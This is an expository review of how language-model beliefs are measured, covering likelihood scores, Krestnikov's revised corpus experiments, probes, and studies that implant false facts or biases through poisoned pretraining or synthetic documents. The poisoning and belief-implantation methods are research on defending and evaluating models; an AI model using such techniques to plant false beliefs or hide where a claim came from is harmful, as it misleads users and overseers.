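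The probability score for TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, closely resembles the family share. *TruthFlow* (2025) calls it MC2. But TruthfulQA's human-written lists of true and false answers cover only some of what a model could say. Adding another false answer always lowers the score, so there is no fixed value that a model without a preference should have. The companion score, MC1, counts a question as correct if the best true answer is more probable than each false one separately, so varied errors can inflate it just as they inflate pair accuracy.

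Krestnikov adopted the family share as his main measure in the November version. He applied it to models with 86 million parameters trained on the contradictory corpus with random errors. The test used problems from the training text, so a model might have memorized the error that appeared with each one. The table compares his results with two kinds of frequency-matching model. One has memorized the error for each problem and gives it the full 0.5. The other has memorized none and divides the 0.5 evenly among eight possible errors, close to the average of 8.2 in one of his test sets.

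| Measure | No preference, remembers the errors | No preference, remembers none | Measured at 86 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy | 50% | 100% | 87.4% |
| Realized share | 50% | 89% | 77.6% |
| Family share | 50% | 50% | 59.0% |

A model with no preference could produce a pair accuracy of 87.4% or a realized share of 77.6%. The family share has the same null in both columns, and 59.0% is above it. So these models favour correct solutions, but only modestly, with the correct solution about 1.4 times as probable as all the wrong ones combined. The excess over 50% is about three times as large for the realized share as for the family share, and about four times as large for pair accuracy.

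On the same corpus, the smaller models showed no preference. Their pair accuracy exceeded their family share by 53.1 percentage points at 3.5 million parameters, 52.5 at 12 million and 45.1 at 26 million. Pair accuracy never exceeded 89.2% in these runs, so the family shares were at most about 36%, 37% and 44%. On the standard corpus, where each problem appears only once, models with 12 million or more parameters showed a preference, but Krestnikov considers the effect established only at 86 million, where it appears on both corpora.

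### One false rule, then two

The multi-rule sweep shows the flaw most clearly. In March, it was central to the argument that models favour whatever is easiest to compress. Krestnikov trained his smallest models on corpora with one, two, three, five or ten false rules for each type of problem. For each incorrect solution, the program chose one of the rules at random. The table gives the original results, averaged over four seeds, and adds the difference that splitting alone would produce in a frequency-matching model if the rules always gave different answers.

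| False rules | Pair accuracy | Average paired difference (nats per token) | Difference from splitting alone (nats per completion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | −0.0019 | 0 |
| 2 | 77.6% | +0.0152 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 82.8% | +0.0213 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 84.8% | +0.0293 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 88.3% | +0.0440 | 2.30 |

He explained the jump between one false rule and two by the extra information a model needs to reproduce the false solutions. With more than one rule, the model has to store which rule applies to each problem. Because the choice is random, this takes log₂ $N$ bits per problem for $N$ rules, however simple each rule is. On this account, a single false rule can compete with the truth because the model has no choice of rule to store.

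The number of bits needed to encode the selector is the same quantity as the advantage from splitting, which is measured in nats. It makes each particular false completion less probable but doesn't reduce the combined probability of the false completions, which make up half the corpus. The March figures fit this reading. From two rules to ten, the average paired difference grew by a factor of 2.9, and log $N$ grows by a factor of 3.3.

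In the November measurements, pair accuracy rose from 47.0% to 79.1% when the number of rules increased from one to two, but the family share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The second rule had only divided the same amount of probability between two completions. Even the 79.1% is less impressive than it looks, since a model that reproduced the frequencies exactly would have scored 100%.

### The description-length ladder

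In the multi-rule sweep, the number of possible errors rises together with the information needed to describe them. The description-length ladder tested again whether compression matters, by varying how long a description the false answers need. If compressibility were the cause, the family share should have risen with each step, but the results did not support that explanation. Krestnikov now presents both the sweep and the ladder as negative controls.

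Splitting cannot explain the preference found at every model size on one rung, the single rule that changes only the first multiplication. Each problem on this rung has only one false completion, so the family share, the realized share and the paired comparison all measure the correct completion against that one.

This may be because the rule leaves most of the solution intact. A false rule that applies everywhere gives the model as many examples of wrong steps as of right ones. If only the first multiplication is wrong, any later multiplications in the same text still follow the correct rule, so a model that learns one general way to multiply gets more correct examples than wrong ones.

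### More errors than correct solutions

Corpora with several different wrong solutions to each problem are a harder test. If there are $K$ wrong solutions for every correct one, a frequency-matching model has a family share of $1/(K+1)$. Krestnikov measured the family share at 86 million parameters with two seeds per corpus. He used a less strict selection of problems here, keeping those whose solutions coincide with the text of other problems, because the strict selection would have left no problems with two or more wrong solutions. The result for one wrong solution is therefore lower than the 59.0% above.

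| Wrong solutions per correct one | Null | Family share | Family share, length-matched subset | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% | 79.4% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% | 76.3% |

With four wrong solutions to each correct one, the wrong solutions together have almost two thirds of the probability, even though a pair accuracy of 76.3% looks like success. A model that drew its answer from this set would therefore be wrong more often than right.

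The models still give the correct solution more than its frequency would predict. The excess over the null grows from 6.3 points to 11.6 and then 16.1 as errors become more common. On the length-matched subset, it grows from 7.3 points to 7.6 and then 11.4. With only two seeds, the exact sizes are uncertain, but the excess doesn't disappear.

An excess of this kind can arise without a preference for truth. Suppose that every solution has four steps and that each wrong solution has one error, in a random step. When half of the solutions are wrong, a given step is wrong in one solution out of eight. A model might learn this rate but not track whether a solution already contains an error. It would then give the fully correct solution a probability of $(7/8)^4$, or 0.586, and all the solutions with exactly one error a total of $4 \times (1/8) \times (7/8)^3$, or 0.335. Its family share would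 be 64% without any tendency to favour correct solutions as such.

With two and four wrong solutions per correct one, the same calculation gives 56% and 50%. The three values exceed the null by 14, 22 and 30 points, and the measured excesses on the full set are about half as large in each case. This is only a sketch of an alternative explanation, because the number of steps is invented and the pattern fits the length-matched figures less well. It would also explain why a false rule that applies to every step produces no excess, while one that changes only a single multiplication does.

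### A selector that the model can learn

The remaining control changes how predictable the errors are but not how the family share counts them. In the multi-rule sweep, the program chose the false rule at random. With a learnable selector, the problem determines which false rule applies. A model that learns this connection can predict the false completion exactly, so the false half of the corpus becomes compact again.

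This comparison would be useless for pair accuracy. A frequency-matching model that had learned the selector would give one false completion the full 0.5, and its pair accuracy would fall from 100% to a tie. The null of the family share is 50% with either kind of selector, so splitting alone cannot change the share.

Krestnikov found that the family share did shift when the selector became learnable, and he extended the work to models with 1.12 to 3.08 billion parameters. This is the best remaining evidence that predictable falsehoods compete better with the truth, but it does not show that compression is the cause. The corpora he compared were not otherwise matched, and some of the shares were below 50%, which he has not been able to explain. The largest models had also been trained on only 44% of their corpus. He reports the shift as a measurement and offers compression as one interpretation.

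### Which claims remain

Most of the findings about coherent errors survive, because splitting needs more than one false completion.

| Claim in the March version | Position in November |
|---|---|
| Models of all four sizes favour correct solutions over random errors | Holds at 86 million parameters, with a much smaller preference; not established below that size |
| A second false rule restores most of the preference | Withdrawn |
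| The experiments show that compressibility drives the preference | Withdrawn; compression remains a motivation and a possible reading of the selector result |
| Models favour true names over random substitutes in Wikipedia | Withdrawn; the scores have no usable null |
| A single coherent false rule removes the preference | Holds for the original false rules, but not for the single rule on the ladder |
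| Models follow whichever coherent rule is more common | Holds |

The withdrawals affect the paper's most reassuring claim, that ordinary, uncoordinated mistakes hardly harm a model because they are so varied. The finding that a model follows a consistent falsehood when that falsehood is more common than the truth does not depend on the inflated score.

### Where the family share fails

The first problem with the new measure is that it needs a complete list of errors. Such a list is possible when a program generates the errors, but nobody can list every false completion of "Humans use" in ordinary text. A partial list has the same problem as MC2.

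A subtler problem is that real models spread some probability over answers that never appeared in their training data, and a sum over many wrong answers collects all of it. Krestnikov checked this with clean models, which he trained only on correct solutions and which would score 100% on a perfect measure. At 86 million parameters, the family share was 99.7%. At 3.5 million it was only 64.1%, which means the false family received more than a third of the probability it shared with the correct answer.

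A family share below 50% doesn't show that small models prefer falsehoods. Suppose a small model trained on the contradictory corpus has no preference, but the half of its probability meant for correct solutions leaks at the same rate as in the clean model. The correct completion would keep 64.1% of 0.5, so the family share would be about 32% instead of 50%. Given the range of pair accuracies in these runs, the measured share at this size must lie between about 19% and 36%, which is compatible with no preference or a small one in either direction.

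The leak at 86 million parameters is small in this calibration, so it is unlikely to have distorted the 59.0% much, and if anything it would have lowered that figure. But the 99.7% doesn't apply to every test. In the separate experiment described earlier, clean models of the same size fell well short of 100%, even on completions of equal length. The amount of leakage also depends on the model's architecture.

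On Wikipedia text, the leak is large enough to obscure the measurement. Krestnikov took paragraphs with a single name and listed every possible substitute from the three smallest categories in his data (locations, events, and national, religious or political groups), an average of 2,764 false completions per problem. Clean models, trained only on unaltered paragraphs, had family shares of 1.7% to 5.6%, depending on size. Models trained on a mixture of true and randomly substituted names had shares of 1.6% to 4.0%.

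A share of 5.6% against 2,764 alternatives means that the correct name is roughly 160 times as probable as the average substitute, so the largest clean models had learned a good deal about which name belongs in the gap. Their shares are low because they also left a little probability on each of thousands of other names, and the total was many times larger than the probability of the correct name. Comparing these numbers with a null of 50% would therefore wrongly suggest that a model trained on nothing but the original text overwhelmingly prefers false names. With so many alternatives, pair accuracy and the family share mislead in opposite directions, because even a weak model can give the correct name the higher probability in nearly every pair, while even a fairly good one cannot get its family share anywhere near 50%.

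The check works better with one consistent substitute per name, because the probability of a wrong answer is concentrated in one completion. On completions of equal length, the clean models, which had never seen a false name, scored between 68.9% and 71.9%, and the models trained on an even mixture averaged 52.4%. These figures are rough because the comparison used 25 problems. They still show that a score needs two reference points, 50% for a model with no preference and about 70% for a clean model. A score of 60% would be about halfway between them, even though it is closer to 50% than to 100%.

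A low family share can therefore come from incompetence as well as from a preference for the false answers. A model that cannot multiply has no basis for choosing 42 over 41 or 43. If it gives all five candidates the same probability, its family share is 20%, well below the null for a corpus that is half correct, even though it favours none of them. To separate the two explanations, a researcher can train a clean model of the same size and architecture and measure how far its share falls below 100% on the same problems. A share below the null is evidence of a preference for falsehood only if the clean model can do the task. Researchers studying a language model that someone else trained on web text usually have neither a complete false family nor a clean model to compare it with.

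## Tracking changed beliefs when existing models are trained further

Researchers can use a model that someone else trained on web text as the baseline for measuring the effect of further training. They score pairs of correct and incorrect completions, train the model further on text that makes chosen claims, and score the same pairs again at successive checkpoints. They don't need to know how often the original training text named Canberra as the capital of Australia, because they are measuring how much the new text changes the score.

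### What subtracting the earlier score removes

Write the paired loss difference at checkpoint $t$ as

$$\Delta_t = b + s_t,$$

where $b$ covers the influences on the pair that stay fixed during training and $s_t$ covers those that change. If "Sydney" is a more common word than "Canberra", or has fewer tokens, that advantage belongs in $b$. Subtracting the score from before training leaves

$$\Delta_t - \Delta_0 = s_t - s_0,$$

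so $b$ drops out without anyone having to estimate it. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.30 for Canberra and 0.20 for Sydney, and further training changes these to 0.10 and 0.40. The paired loss difference falls from +0.41 to −1.39 nats. The change is −1.79, whether Sydney's more familiar name was worth half a nat or two.

Only the change in a pair's difference is unaffected by $b$. A count of flips, meaning pairs whose difference has gone from positive to negative, depends on $b$ because $b$ affects how close to zero each pair starts. If two pairs both lose 2 nats, the one that started at +1 flips and the one that started at +3 does not.

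Some wording effects also change during training, so they remain in the measured shift. Training on text that repeatedly calls Sydney the capital may make the word "Sydney" more probable after many kinds of prompts, including ones unrelated to capitals. Long answers also gain probability as the model learns their wording. Suppose a false answer has four tokens, and the model gives each of the last three a probability of 0.7 before training and 0.98 after seeing the phrase hundreds of times. Those three tokens add about 1 nat to the shift, even if the first token already identifies the answer. Style has an effect too, since training on forum posts raises the probability of anything that sounds like a forum post.

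Two controls help separate such effects from a change in what the model has learned about the claim. One is a second copy of the model, trained the same way on text without the false claims. The other is a set of pairs about things the new text never mentions.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) used a version of the first control. They trained models from scratch, with and without a small amount of text that always favoured one product over another or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison, and then turned them all into chatbots. They compared the probability of "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" with that of the same sentence with the brands swapped. Both sentences contain the same words, so a difference in how common the brand names are doesn't favour either sentence. Word order can still make one sentence more likely,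 and the models trained without the added text give a baseline for that effect.

Even after the chatbot training, the model still leaned measurably towards the answers favoured in the text. Zhang and colleagues tested this with questions they had kept out of the training text, ten for each of 100 comparisons. The text did cover the comparisons themselves, so the result applies to new wordings of the trained claims, not to their consequences.

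### Fifty-two facts and four proportions of false text

Churina and colleagues tracked the score as they further trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on text about 52 facts. The text was written in the styles of news reports, encyclopedias, forums, social media and academic papers. Each fact had one correct and one false answer, such as "puck" and "ball" for the rubber object that hockey players hit. The false answers appeared in 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the text.

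They measured belief by the paired loss difference. They also had the models write answers and sorted these into correct, false and neither. The table gives the share of written answers that were false across all four model sizes, and the average loss difference on the first token of the answer for the 3-billion-parameter model at the end of training. The last column gives the difference for a frequency-matching model of the new text alone.

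| Proportion of false text | False written answers | First-token difference, 3 billion parameters (nats) | Difference from the new text's frequencies alone (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5–9% | +3 to +4 | +2.20 |
| 0.5 | 27–33% | −1.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | above 55% | −4.5 | −2.20 |
| 1.0 | above 55% | −7.3 | no lower limit |

The two highest proportions flip more than 55% of responses, but a proportion of 50% flips only about 30%. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which reports more than 55% for proportions of "50–100%".

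Typically, between 25% and 35% of written answers matched neither candidate, a category the paired score does not have. For example, when a tenth of the text was false, the 3-billion-parameter model gave 64% correct answers, 8% false ones and 28% that were neither.

Churina and colleagues also say, mistakenly, that summing an answer's token log-likelihoods makes answers of different lengths comparable. Summed losses grow with length, so the comparison favors shorter answers. Subtracting the score from before training would remove much of this bias, but their main classification uses only the sign of the difference at each checkpoint.

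They interpret the results as false claims overwriting the model's factual knowledge. The table also fits a simpler description, that the models learned how often the new text gave each answer. The average difference falls as the proportion of false text rises, and its sign at 0.1 and 0.9 matches those frequencies. The value at 0.5 is harder to explain, since the new text was balanced and the original training text presumably favoured the truth. But this value is the difference after further training, not the change from the original model, so it may include an advantage that some false answers had because of their wording. The differences also varied widely between questions, with a standard deviation of roughly 3 to 6 nats.

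The abruptness they describe in the flips may come from counting signs. The share of pairs favouring the false answer tended to stay level for a while and then rise quickly. But a difference that declines steadily from +2 to −2 nats changes sign only once, so if many pairs start at similar values, the share can jump even though each preference moved gradually. The average first-token difference also measures the size of the change. With entirely false text, it was +0.5 in the 3-billion-parameter model at step 100, −4.8 at step 1,161 and −7.3 at step 11,610. Most of the change therefore came in the first tenth of training, although three checkpoints can't show whether it was sudden.

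The earliest checkpoints in this analysis came from 100 to 1,200 steps into training. Churina and colleagues first saw a shift at about 1,000 steps when the training text was entirely false, so some of the "early" scores were measured after the model had begun to change. We also can't assume that the original model knew every answer in every format. Before any further training, the model in the paper's hockey example picked "hockey stick" in a multiple-choice version and answered "no" when asked whether the object was a puck.

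As a control, Churina and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the same schedule with no false text. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a commonsense test and one of the four benchmarks they used, fell by 15 to 17 percentage points by the later checkpoints. Models of the same size trained on false text fell by 12 to 16 points on average, depending on the proportion of false text. The researchers attribute the loss to the falsehoods, but these figures suggest that training on a narrow set of short texts was enough to cause it. Scoring the control model on the 52 pairs would show how much of the shift in preference also comes from the training itself.

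### When untrained items move too

The second control, pairs that the new text never mentions, can change the conclusion. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about invented companies, people and products. Another language model wrote these documents as though a chosen set of claims were true. To check whether a trained model treated the inventions as real, the researchers gave it a prompt such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. The score is the probability of "real" divided by the sum of the two.

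In Qwen3-14B, the average score for the entities in the documents rose from 25% to 95%. That rise alone doesn't show that the model thoroughly learned the belief, because scores also rose for fictional entities unrelated to the documents. The score for the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, rose from 3% to 53%, and Harry Potter's rose from 1% to 55%. The average gap between real entities and made-up ones that the documents never mentioned shrank from 87 percentage points to 31.

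Much of the 70-point rise could reflect a greater general tendency to continue with "real", because training changed that word's advantage over "fictional". The before-and-after comparison would cancel out only a fixed advantage.

Nutter and colleagues also tried training an earlier version of the model, from before its chatbot training, and adding the resulting change in parameters to the finished chatbot. The score for the target entities was then 98%, slightly higher than before, but the gap between real and made-up entities stayed at 70 points. The two methods score nearly the same on the trained items, so the target score alone would not show how much they differ on the untrained ones.

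### Why transfer is better evidence

Further training usually works by raising the probability of the training text. If the test uses the same wording, a shift towards the trained answer mainly shows that training did what it was designed to do. A model could produce this shift by memorising a string of words, without changing its other predictions.

Testing an answer that the trained claim implies but the new text never gives can rule out memorisation. Suppose the text says in many ways that Sydney is Australia's capital. A prompt about a short walk from the Australian parliament could then have two possible completions, "Bondi Beach" and "Lake Burley Griffin", which is in Canberra. If neither name appears in the new text, memorised sentences can't directly explain a shift towards Bondi Beach. But the model may have become more likely to mention anything connected with Sydney, so the same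 completions should also be compared after a prompt about a famous sight in Australia. A larger shift after the parliament prompt would be evidence that the model connects the new claim with where parliament sits.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a large test of this kind in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They started from the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a core belief about oneself shapes a person's immediate thoughts, as well as how they cope, what they remember and how they explain events. They trained ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on about 340 brief reactions to everyday situations. They trained a separate version of each model for each of six core beliefs, using reactions written as if by someone who believes they are worthless, unlovable or incapable, or believes the opposite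 of one of these.

The test had 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief, so random choice would pick each belief 16.7% of the time. The researchers counted the reply with the highest average log-likelihood per token as the model's choice. Their main results use the 60 situations that covered topics absent from the training questions, such as coping and memory. On these, the trained versions chose the belief they were trained on 31% to 41% of the time, 14 to 24 percentage points more often than the same models did before training.

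Several checks tested whether the shift came from wording shared with the training text. None of the test replies appeared word for word in that text, and only 1.7% shared a sequence of five words with it. Items were also ranked by how much more closely the matching reply resembled the training text than the other options did. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 39 points for the top third of items and 15 points for the bottom third, so resemblance increases the shift but does not explain all of it.

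The models favored the specific belief they were trained on, not just its gloomy or cheerful tone. When they chose a reply of the same tone as the trained belief, they picked the trained belief 46% to 52% of the time, compared with 33% for an even split among the three beliefs of that tone. The exception was training on "unlovable", which raised choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable".

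The effect of the same sentences also depended on their framing. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 22.0 points when the model learned them as its own replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. The model learned to predict the sentences about equally well in each case, so their wording alone probably doesn't explain the shifts.

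However, a before-and-after comparison can still include changes that don't come from training on the belief itself. Training on emotionally neutral replies to the same situations raised choices of "worthy" by 14 to 24 points in the three models tested, which is as large as the main effect. The versions trained on "worthy" chose it only 5 to 17 points more often than the neutral versions did. The average over all six beliefs avoids this problem because a model chooses exactly one reply per situation, so a gain for one belief has to come from the others. A claim about a single belief requires the neutral model as its baseline.

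Wu and colleagues also tested how much of the shift depended on the situations. They scored each reply after the bare instruction "Say something" and subtracted that from its score after the situation, much as PMI does. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the shift from about 22 points to 6.1, and the trained belief's share among replies of the same tone fell to 36%, close to the 33% expected by chance. Most of the effect therefore came from the model becoming more likely to produce such replies after any prompt.

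Wu and colleagues take this to mean that the belief is largely independent of the situation. That is plausible for a belief about oneself, since someone who feels incapable may say so whatever the topic. But the model could produce the same result if it had learned a manner of speaking rather than a belief, and the likelihoods of the six replies can't distinguish between these explanations.

A test on unrelated questions is more informative. The researchers added the option "I don't know" to multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and looked only at questions that both the "incapable" and the "capable" versions answered correctly without it. The "incapable" versions assigned "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the "capable" versions did. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the probabilities were 20.3% and 3.6%. The phrase's presence in the training replies is unlikely to explain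 this, because it appeared in only 4 of the 343 replies for "incapable" and in 5 of those for "worthless", which had a smaller effect on this test. The test still compares likelihoods, because the models wrote no answers, but its questions are very different from the training text.

### Implanted facts

Studies that implant a single false fact mostly judge what the model writes rather than comparing likelihoods. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents for 24 false facts, one at a time. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one.

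One of their experiments supports testing on untrained items. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied their diversity, from paraphrases of a single description to many kinds of document. Greater diversity made little difference to the model's answers about the fact itself, but it greatly improved answers about the fact's consequences. With direct questions alone, they could not have distinguished a claim the model can only repeat from one it also uses elsewhere.

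Success depended on how plausible the false fact was. The models usually kept conceivable falsehoods when challenged, but claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, held up less well. Slocum and colleagues measured how probable the model made the false option in multiple-choice questions before the further training, and this accounted for around 60% of the variation in success between facts on most of their measures. The same model's ratings of how plausible each fact was predicted success less well. The starting score is therefore worth reporting alongside the change, because an equal shift may be much easier to produce for one claim than for another.

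In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, with each document's fact stated before it in a marked part of the prompt. They then tested the model by putting new false facts, absent from training, in the same part of the prompt. A judge counted an answer as showing belief if it followed the fact without naming the prompt as the source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% in the original model to 86% after training. Part of the rise came from the trained model naming the source less often, because the original model sometimes followed the fact but nearly always said where it came from.

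Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the prompt, to suppress the remaining attributions. This raised the measured rate on some tests, but they warn that it also made the measure harder to trust, since the model may have learned only to stop mentioning its source. A likelihood score on wording the model was trained on has the same weakness even without this reward, because the model may have learned only to reproduce the wording.

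## Where the score disagrees with what models say and encode

Comparing likelihoods is only one way to find out what a model has learned. Researchers can also let the model write an answer, ask it how probable an answer is, or train a small classifier to predict the answer from the model's internal activations. These methods often give different results for the same model, and the paired score can be higher or lower than the others.

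### Recognising a solution and writing one

Krestnikov had his 86-million-parameter models write solutions to 500 test problems. Models trained on coherent errors solved 35.5%, while those trained on random errors solved 52.8% despite a pair accuracy of 87.4%. That pair accuracy was measured on problems in the training text, but earlier runs scored 85.2% on new problems, so having seen the problems explains little of the gap between the two measures.

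The gap depends heavily on the type of problem. The table covers models trained on random errors. The pair accuracies come from the March version and the written solutions from the November version. The two columns use different test problems.

| Type of problem | Pair accuracy | Solved in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring | 100.0% | 70.4% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 99.2% | 0% |
| Differentiation | 81.9% | 79.5% |
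| Equation solving | 75.5% | 61.0% |

In multi-step arithmetic, the models almost always gave the correct solution a higher likelihood than the incorrect one, yet they never wrote a correct solution. This is possible because scoring supplies all the earlier tokens of a completion, a procedure called teacher forcing. When a model writes a solution, it builds on its own earlier tokens, so one wrong digit can make the rest of the solution wrong.

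Suppose a model is completing "347 × 28 =" and gives the digits of the correct answer, 9716, probabilities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. The test's incorrect answer is 9816. The model gives the 8 a probability of 0.1 and the other digits the same probabilities as before, so the correct answer is three times as probable and the pair counts as a success. But if the model gives 5 a probability of 0.35 as the second digit, 5 is the most probable digit there, and the model writes a wrong number. The paired test doesn't detect this because neither completion has a 5 in that position.

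Small error rates also add up over a long solution. If a model's most probable digit is right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will write 20 correct digits in a row only 36% of the time. A paired test can be much easier than writing out the answer, since a model could reject 9815 just because 7 × 8 ends in 6, without being able to work out the product. Krestnikov attributes the failure in arithmetic to carrying, which has to be exact across many digits.

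Written answers can also make a preference for correct solutions look stronger than it is. Under greedy decoding, the model always writes its most probable next token. In the earlier example, half of the probability is on 42 and the rest is divided among 41, 43, 45 and 48, so the model writes 42 every time. If the other half were all on one wrong answer, small differences would decide which of the two it writes. Models trained on random errors could therefore solve more problems than models trained on coherent errors without preferring correct answers, so their lead of 52.8% to 35.5% is weak evidence of a preference. The same caution applies to Krestnikov's report that only generation separates the two kinds of training below 86 million parameters.

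Even when errors are divided among several wrong answers, greedy decoding can miss a correct answer that is more probable than any of them. If the correct answer, 42, has a probability of 0.4, and 51, 53 and 56 have 0.2 each, the most probable first digit is 5, with a total of 0.6, so the model writes a wrong answer. This seems to matter little for short factual answers. Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and greedy answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Sampling 1,000 answers and choosing the one with the highest likelihood raised this only to 22.3%.

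Models can also do worse when researchers rank the options by log-probability than when they prompt the models for an answer, as *HEAD-QA v2* (2025) found by a notable margin on healthcare exam questions. One likely reason is that likelihood scoring presents each option by itself, so a model cannot compare the options and rule some out. However, *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) shows that seeing the options can make a test too easy, because models can use shortcuts in multiple-choice questions to pick an answer they could not have produced. It recommends having the model answer freely and checking whether the result matches a reference answer.

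### What probes find inside the model

At each layer, a language model turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations or hidden states. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to predict something from these numbers, such as whether an answer is correct.

Gekhman and colleagues compared probes with output probabilities by the share of answer pairs each ranked correctly. They used three scores based on the output: the likelihood of the answer, its likelihood adjusted for length, and the probability that the model generates "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. They define a model as having hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations ranks significantly more pairs correctly than the best score based on its output.

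The questions, about 1,700 in all, covered people's spouses, books' authors, products' manufacturers and musicians' record labels. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its number with a BMW engine. The table shows scores from Google's Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Correct? | Likelihood | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
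| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Likelihood ranks three of the pairs correctly, the probability of "True" ranks five, and the probe ranks all eight. Yet the probe gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct, so it is better at ranking these answers than at classifying each one separately.

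Over all questions, the probes beat the best output score by a relative average of 40%. For example, if the output score ranked 50% of the pairs correctly, a probe with that advantage would rank 70% correctly. The advantage was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama 3 8B. The probability of "True" was the best output score in every setting, so part of what likelihood misses can be measured from the model's outputs alone.

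On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect one although the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. This limits how useful the extra knowledge is in practice. Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 samples gave 23.7% accuracy, little better than choosing by likelihood. Adding the reference answer to the samples wherever it was missing raised accuracy to 32.0%.

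The probe has an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on labelled examples from 2,000 separate questions about the same four kinds of fact, while the output scores had no such training. Some of its lead may come from learning how to combine information, rather than from knowledge that the output lacks.

### How much of the knowledge is hidden

A model can answer badly even when its output probabilities contain most of the information needed to answer correctly. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single edit. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

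The researchers then measured the margin, the log-probability of "YES" minus that of "NO". A randomly chosen valid conclusion had a larger margin than a randomly chosen invalid one 88.7% of the time. For a probe, the figure was 96.4%. But every margin was above zero, so "YES" was always more likely than "NO", even for invalid conclusions. Replacing zero with a single higher cut-off raised accuracy to 81.0%.

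A bias towards "YES" would not affect a paired comparison, because it shifts both margins equally. Suppose the margin is +5 for a valid conclusion and +4 for an invalid one. The model answers "YES" to both, but the difference of 1 still favours the valid conclusion.

In Qwen3-8B, the margin ranked conclusions correctly 98.0% of the time and the probe 98.9%. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what others call hidden knowledge is already in the output. That is convincing for their logic problems, but a badly placed cut-off cannot explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because their measure also depends only on rankings. It may matter more that the logic problems contain everything a model needs in the prompt, while Gekhman and colleagues' questions, such as naming the spouse of an obscure person, require recalling a fact from training.

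Probes, like likelihoods, can pick up the wrong signal. Villuri and colleagues found that a probe could separate valid from invalid conclusions 96.2% of the time with the premises included. It could still do so 81.7% of the time without them, because many of the invalid conclusions were implausible by themselves. On pairs that used the same words in different roles, removing the premises lowered the probe's accuracy from 91.5% to 59.2%, which is better evidence that the model had used the premises. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten simple features of the visible text, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did.

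A probe may instead detect how hard a question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Probes that read a different model's activations did about as well as probes that read the model's own. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so signs that one model would answer incorrectly also predicted errors by another.

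Ashuach and colleagues then tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Probes on a model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% over probes on the other model's activations for factual questions, but none for mathematics. This suggests that activations contain some information about which facts a particular model can recall. It also means that a successful probe shows that a model has such information only if it beats a probe on another model.

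### Asking the model

Researchers can also question a model instead of training a probe, but early evidence suggested that this misses much of what the model has learned. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested six models, from the 80-million-parameter Flan-T5 small to GPT-3.5. They compared the probabilities each model gave to sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", then showed the model both sentences and asked which was better English. Comparing probabilities generally gave similar or better results than asking. The models' answers also matched their probabilities less well as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to such a question doesn't prove that a model hasn't learned the grammar.

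More capable models can give a useful summary of what they believe when asked for a probability. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. The models answered 16 prompts about each case. One asked for a numerical probability, two for a choice among five levels of likelihood, and thirteen for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at given odds.

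They assumed that all 16 responses depended on a single hidden number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. They estimated this number from some responses and used it to predict others. For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

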